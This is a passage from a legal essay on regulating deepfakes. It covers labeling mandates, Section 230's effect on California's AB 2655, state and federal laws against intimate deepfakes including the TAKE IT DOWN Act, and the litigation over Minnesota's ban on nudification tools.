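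Mendez ruled against this law too, but under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act rather than the First Amendment. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing any part of AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble, and leaves their free-speech claims undecided. According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025), Mendez said at the hearing that no part of AB 2655 could be salvaged, so the order blocks the labeling requirement along with the removal requirement. California has appealed, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over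 Deep Fake Law* reports that the companies have asked the Ninth Circuit to keep the law blocked.

If the ruling stands, it will be a serious practical obstacle to Hasen's proposal at the state level. Even if *Zauderer* allowed a state to make platforms label users' videos, Section 230 could still prevent it. Congress could amend the statute, and other courts may read it differently. The judge in X's Minnesota case rejected the company's claim that Section 230 overrides that state's ban.

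States can also require the person who makes a deepfake to label it, and Section 230 does not protect her from liability for her own video. The law is less certain for people who repost it. Blitz would extend disclosure rules to those who knowingly spread deepfakes, but Section 230 protects users as well as companies from being treated as the publisher of someone else's material.

AB 2655 would have been hard to defend under Blitz's test even without Section 230. Like AB 2839, it covered fakes likely to hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. A platform therefore had to decide whether a video was fake, whether it might lose a candidate votes, and whether it was satire, which the law exempted but did not define. Blitz's argument that political opponents can agree on what is synthetic applies only to the first decision.

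X Corp. also objects that people could sue a platform for labeling or removing too little, but not for labeling or removing too much. The imbalance was real, though X has an interest in emphasizing the burden. To avoid a lawsuit, a platform might label genuine footage as fake, which would damage the trust in recordings that Blitz wants to protect.

### Campaign committees and AI companies

A narrower rule would apply only to campaign committees' own ads. Mendez's point about creative work is weaker there, because a committee's attack ad is closer to the political advertising that disclosure laws already cover. His objection to singling out speakers would still apply. On Blitz's theory, an anonymous fake can mislead viewers just as much as a committee's, so the rule would leave much of the problem unaddressed. But intermediate scrutiny does not generally require government to solve a whole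 problem at once. The rule would still have to cover flattering ads, unlike Montana's disclaimer law, which applied only to negative ones.

Another approach is to build the disclosure into the file. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, a 2019 House bill, would have required creators to add a digital watermark and a written description. California's AI Transparency Act instead puts the main duty on companies with widely used generative AI systems. They must embed hidden data about a file's origin in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and offer users a visible label. A 2025 amendment postponed the law's start to August 2, 2026.

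This approach fits *Zauderer* better than Hasen's does, since a company that marks its own system's output is disclosing a fact about its own product. A challenge by the AI company xAI to a California law may show how far courts will accept that reasoning. The law requires AI companies to disclose what they used to train their models, and a district court refused to block it. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm that decision. The California law only covers descriptions of training data, though, whereas this approach requires marking a user's video, and the user may have a separate objection if the mark is visible and changes her work.

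The most determined forgers can also try to strip watermarks out or use software that does not add them. Hidden data does little for viewers unless their app displays it.

### When a label is worth requiring

Under Blitz's argument, labeling mandates are easiest to justify when experts can identify a deepfake but ordinary viewers cannot easily do so. This is because officials must be able to prove that a video is fake to enforce a mandate, and viewers who can easily tell for themselves do not need the label.

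When Blitz wrote, several groups were working on deepfake detectors. Computer scientists at the University at Buffalo looked for inconsistent reflections in a person's eyes, and Microsoft had a program that estimated the chance that someone had manipulated a video. Blitz doubts such tools partly because of a warning from the computer scientist Hany Farid that advances in detection can also help forgers evade it. To describe the burden of checking each clip, Blitz borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam, who argued that people have lost their privacy at home if they must seal the windows and sit silently in the dark to keep it.

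Help from platforms could weaken the case for requiring labels more than detection software does. The crowdsourced notes on X, which Mendez counted against California's ban, are the kind of help Blitz has in mind. But a note may not appear until most people have already seen the fake. If deepfakes spread as fast as California's expert said, that is a reason to have a label on them from the start.

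If viewers don't notice a label or don't believe it, they will still take the fake for a real recording, and the state will have a better argument for a ban. But a label can succeed in Blitz's sense even if the video still influences people. Someone who knows a scene is synthetic may dislike the candidate more after watching it, as she might after seeing a cruel cartoon. The video then persuades her as political expression rather than as faked evidence, and Blitz's theory gives the government no special power over that kind of persuasion.

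Labeling laws could also make unlabeled deepfakes more convincing, because viewers who expect fakes to carry a notice may put more trust in videos without one. If honest satirists label their videos and foreign propagandists don't, the law could leave voters worse off.

### Protecting marks of authenticity

As an alternative to labeling deepfakes, Blitz proposes that private companies develop ways to certify genuine recordings and that the law punish people who forge the certification. His model is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law at issue in *Corley*. Under that law, copyright owners design their own digital locks, and the government restricts the tools for breaking them.

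Chesney and Citron describe a service that continuously records a person's life and stores the footage in a form nobody can alter. If a deepfake showed someone taking a bribe, that person could produce a certified record of where they had been. The service would be useful only if people trusted the company to keep its records complete and unaltered. A ban on forging its certificates would protect that trust, much as a ban on forging a register of medal winners protects trust in the register.

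A law against faking a company's authentication mark would avoid many of the problems with labels. Satirists would not have to add anything to their videos, and officials would need to show only that someone had faked the mark, without judging whether a clip hurts a candidate. Blitz compares such marks to those of the firms that authenticate baseball cards. A forged certificate is much easier to separate from artistic expression than a video is, and a seller who used one to cheat a buyer would be committing ordinary fraud.

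But Blitz does not think authentication can replace other regulation. If people can trust only certified footage, they will have to doubt recordings they once readily believed. He compares this to the way security threats pushed people from open computers toward phones that Apple and Google control closely. Relying on certification would seriously disadvantage people outside the system, such as a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone. The officers could more easily dismiss her genuine video as fake because it lacked a certificate.

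## Laws against nonconsensual intimate deepfakes

A label can stop a fake campaign video from deceiving voters, but it does much less to protect someone shown in an intimate deepfake, such as a fake nude or sex video. Blitz discusses deepfake pornography for about a page, in a section on creative fiction, and notes that it often comes with a disclaimer saying it is fiction. If viewers don't think they are seeing a real photo or video, his argument about faked evidence gives no reason to ban it.

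Blitz thinks a ban on intimate deepfakes could possibly be justified even when everyone knows the video is fake. Like Chesney and Citron, he accepts that victims may still feel humiliation and fear, and he notes that courts already allow some lawsuits over emotional distress. He adds that obscenity, like defamation, has no First Amendment protection. He finds the right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name and likeness, less useful. It generally applies only to uses for commercial gain, and people who make harmful deepfakes often earn nothing directly from them.

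### What the state laws cover

Blitz cites early statutes from California and Virginia but does not apply his test to them. Neither statute requires proof that the image fooled anyone. California's lets the person depicted sue someone who makes or shares an intimate deepfake knowing that she did not consent, and a disclaimer is not a defense. Virginia's makes it a crime to maliciously share or sell such images to coerce, harass or intimidate.

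Many states have followed. In July 2025, the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor counted at least 26 that penalized making or distributing sexually explicit deepfakes, in the online journal Jotwell. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, lists 22 states with criminal laws and says the list is incomplete. She describes a New York case that shows why legislators acted. Patrick Carey put the faces of more than a dozen women, many of them former classmates, into pornographic videos and posted them with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers. New York had no law against making such images of adults, so prosecutors could charge him only after they found a video of a victim who had been underage.

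The laws define the images differently. Indiana's covers anything made or altered with software, which could include a cartoon. Mohlin gives the example of a 1984 drawing in *The Nation* of a naked Henry Kissinger having sex with the globe, which might be a crime in Indiana if someone drew it on a computer today. Florida's and Minnesota's definitions depend on what the image shows, such as another person's body presented as the victim's. California's criminal law and South Dakota's apply only if a reasonable person would believe the image is authentic.

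California uses almost the same wording in its election law, and Mohlin thinks this is a mistake. A fake of a candidate works only if voters believe it, but people who make intimate deepfakes usually aren't trying to convince anyone. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X, although they placed her in implausible scenes. Blitz's theory supports Mohlin's distinction, because an authenticity requirement fits the harm Blitz wants to prevent and therefore misses much of the harm intimate deepfakes do.

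### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers genuine images and "digital forgeries". If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological harm, and that the image does not depict a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor.

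Under the act, a digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person when a reasonable viewer looks at it as a whole. This brings the act closer to Blitz's theory than a law like Indiana's, but its test is how an image looks rather than what viewers believe about it, which is what matters to Blitz. A picture can look exactly like a photograph and still fool nobody because the caption says that AI made it.

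State laws differ on whether such a label defeats liability. Louisiana exempts recordings with a clear notice on screen throughout, while Florida does not accept a disclaimer as a defense. The federal act does not address the question. Mohlin thinks it probably allows the defense, because its definition matches one in the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue, but leaves out that bill's statement that labels make no difference. The omission gives this reading some support, and courts often resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. But the DEFIANCE Act used the same "indistinguishable" wording, so its drafters evidently thought an image could carry a label and still meet the definition.

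A labeling defense is strongest for a watermark across the picture, since anyone who looks at the whole image will see it, and weaker for a caption that disappears when someone copies the file. If labels defeat liability, the act stays close to Blitz's theory, but anyone can escape it by adding a few words. If they don't, the act punishes some images that deceive nobody, and the government must justify punishing them on another ground.

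Prosecutors have begun to use the act. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler was sentenced in September 2026 to 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. That is far more than the act allows for publishing one image, so it is hard to tell from this case how courts would treat a synthetic image published without threats. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*.

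### The same image with and without a label

Suppose a man makes a realistic nude image of a woman he knew at school, who is not a public figure. He could post it as a photo leaked from her phone or with "AI-generated" printed across it. Blitz does not discuss this example, but his questions give very different results for the two posts.

| Question | Posted as a real leak | Marked as AI-made |
|---|---|---|
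| Does it cause a harm the law already punishes? | Yes, probably defamation | Possibly emotional distress |
| Do viewers take it for a camera's record? | Yes | No |
| Is the law viewpoint-neutral? | Yes, if it covers all such images | Yes, if it covers all such images |
| Is the deception mixed with art or politics? | Probably not | There is no deception |
| Would a label do instead of a ban? | It would end the deception | The image already has one |

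The supposed leak is an easy case because the man falsely tells people that she took or posed for the picture, so a state could punish him under *Alvarez* without relying on Blitz's theory. If she could not prove defamation, the theory would still help, because the man has faked a record that viewers trust. But Blitz prefers labels to bans, and labeling the fake leak would make it the same as the marked image, which may humiliate her almost as much.

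An image marked as fake counts as open fiction, so a state that wants to ban it needs one of the traditional exceptions to free-speech protection. The obscenity exception covers only explicit sexual material without serious value, which leaves out many nude images. It also doesn't depend on consent, so the same test applies to a fake of an unwilling woman and a film with paid actors.

Emotional distress is the better legal ground. The law has long let people sue over outrageous conduct that causes severe distress, and posting a fake nude of a former classmate seems to qualify. Celebrities would have a harder time suing on this ground. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a magazine parody that described Jerry Falwell having sex with his mother and carried a small-print disclaimer that it was not to be taken seriously. The Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress without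 a false statement of fact made with actual malice. A deepfake of a film star that is labeled as fake makes no factual claim either. A court could still distinguish the two cases because the Falwell parody mocked a public man's moral authority, whereas most deepfake pornography makes no comment on the person in it.

### Other reasons for a ban

In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, the article Noti-Victor was reviewing, the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that legislators have often passed these bans without working out what harm they address. Defamation cannot explain a law that bans deepfakes even when they carry a disclaimer, because a disclaimer usually removes the false claim.

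The older privacy torts (grounds for a lawsuit) don't fit intimate deepfakes well either, as Noti-Victor explains in Jotwell. One covers disclosing true private information, but a deepfake reveals nothing true about the victim's body. Another, called false light, requires a falsehood, so it has the same problem as defamation. A third covers appropriating someone's likeness, but it generally requires the defendant to gain some advantage.

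The law professors Mary Anne Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman instead emphasize dignity and sexual autonomy. On their view, the maker of a sexual deepfake wrongs a woman by using her likeness for sex without her consent, whether or not anyone believes the video. This explains better than defamation does why labeling the video as fake is not enough. They also argue that this abuse drives women out of public life, so a court that considers only the maker's speech will overlook the speech that victims give up. But the Supreme Court has not recognized injury to dignity as a general exception to the First Amendment. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it protected hateful picketing near a soldier's funeral, even though the picketing caused the soldier's father great pain. The case leaves some room for their argument because the picketing concerned public issues, and a fake nude of a private person does not.

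Sobel argues that the bans punish an especially offensive use of a person's identity, one that is both pornographic and visually realistic. He distinguishes signs that record something, like photographs, from signs that only resemble it, like drawings, and groups deepfakes that do not claim to document reality with the drawings. In these terms, Blitz's theory lets government punish a drawing that someone passes off as a photograph but gives no reason to punish one that everybody knows is a drawing.

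Sobel then compares these deepfakes to written sexual fantasies about real people, which courts generally protect however disturbing they are. If a man is allowed to write such a story about a woman he knows, it is hard to explain why he should not be allowed to illustrate it. One possible answer is that a realistic image harms her in a way that words do not. Another objection to Sobel's account is that offensiveness has usually been a poor reason to restrict speech, as the Supreme Court's protection of flag burning shows. Sobel largely accepts this and does not claim to have solved the constitutional problem. He advises states to defend their bans openly as restrictions on the content of speech.

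### From real images to invented ones

States have already won that kind of argument in cases about genuine images. Applying strict scrutiny, the high courts of Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law under intermediate scrutiny because it saw the law as a privacy protection, like the rules on medical records. None of these rulings relied on a theory about deception, since the images were real.

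This reasoning applies less clearly to invented images. In *State v. VanBuren*, a woman had sent nude photos to a man, and his girlfriend had posted them. Vermont's court upheld the law but dismissed the charge because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep the photos private. A fake image involves no such expectation, because nobody has entrusted it to anyone and it exposes no secret. Congress seems to have recognized the difference. For a genuine image of an adult, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained it. For a forgery, it requires instead that the person did not consent to publication.

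Mohlin's survey shows that Vermont and Indiana now cover synthetic images under the statutes their courts upheld, but the courts ruled before those changes. Part of their reasoning should still apply, because they also relied on humiliation, harassment and lost jobs, which a fake can cause too, and on the idea that speech about purely private matters has a weaker claim to protection. A state defending its ban would do better to rely on those points than on privacy in the usual sense.

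Cases about children provide a closer precedent. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face on a sexual image of an adult. The court applied strict scrutiny because the image did not record the abuse of any child. It held that the harm to the girl's reputation and emotions justified the law. The decision shows that a ban on synthetic images of a real person can survive strict scrutiny. But courts give government more power to protect children than adults, so a similar law about adults might not survive.

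The Supreme Court has been less willing to allow bans on sexual images of children who do not exist, and struck one down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices could not have imagined AI producing this material on a large scale, and that their reasoning should be reconsidered.

### Minnesota's ban on the tools

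The Eighth Circuit is now considering a Minnesota law about the software used to make intimate deepfakes. In 2026, the state barred website operators and developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, and victims can sue for damages. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable whatever its state of mind. He thinks the appeal may settle whether the First Amendment allows strict liability in such cases.

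Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued days before the law took effect on August 1, arguing that the law is overbroad and restricts speech based on its content. The Justice Department supported the company. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He left the First Amendment question for later.

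Frank did discuss the scale of the problem. His order, which Klasfeld (2026) quotes in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, cites a study of an AI tool launched by a social media site. The study found that in the tool's first 11 days, users made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children. Frank noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, and that Minnesota had concluded that acting against users after the images circulate was not enough.

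On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges were willing to protect xAI for now, but it is unclear which of the company's arguments they found convincing.

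Blitz's theory does little to support Minnesota's law. A user who asks software for a fake nude knows that it is fake, and if he never shares it, nobody else can mistake it for a photograph. The state might have a stronger argument under *Corley*, the DVD case in which an appeals court let the government restrict computer code as a tool. But Minnesota defines the forbidden tool by the pictures it produces, so xAI can reply that the law targets expression. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, says people should shun apps that make fake nudes but calls the statute "ridiculously overbroad".

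### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image, real or synthetic, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements, which took effect in May 2026, and warned a dozen websites that month to comply. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asks people to report platforms that miss the deadline. Section 230, which defeated California's AB 2655, is unlikely to block these requirements, because Congress imposed them in a later, more specific law.

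Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms will remove lawful material. Two days is often too short to investigate a request. The act protects a platform that removes a legal image in good faith, but a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty. X made a similar complaint about AB 2655, and the objection is stronger here because the federal deadline is shorter. Franks's organization, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, supported the criminal provisions but warned that people could easily misuse the removal process.

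Political satire is the hardest case for the removal duty. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. That July, *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic deepfake of him naked in a mock public service announcement. Blitz would fully protect that scene because it is openly fictional, and the act's criminal provision exempts matters of public concern. The removal provision has no such exemption, so a platform asked to remove a clip would have to decide quickly whether the act covered it.

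Victims need fast removal because an image can spread widely before a court hears the case. Congress could keep the deadline and still reduce the risk to satire by extending the public-concern exemption to removal requests. It could also let users contest a removal and penalize people who knowingly file false requests, as copyright law does.
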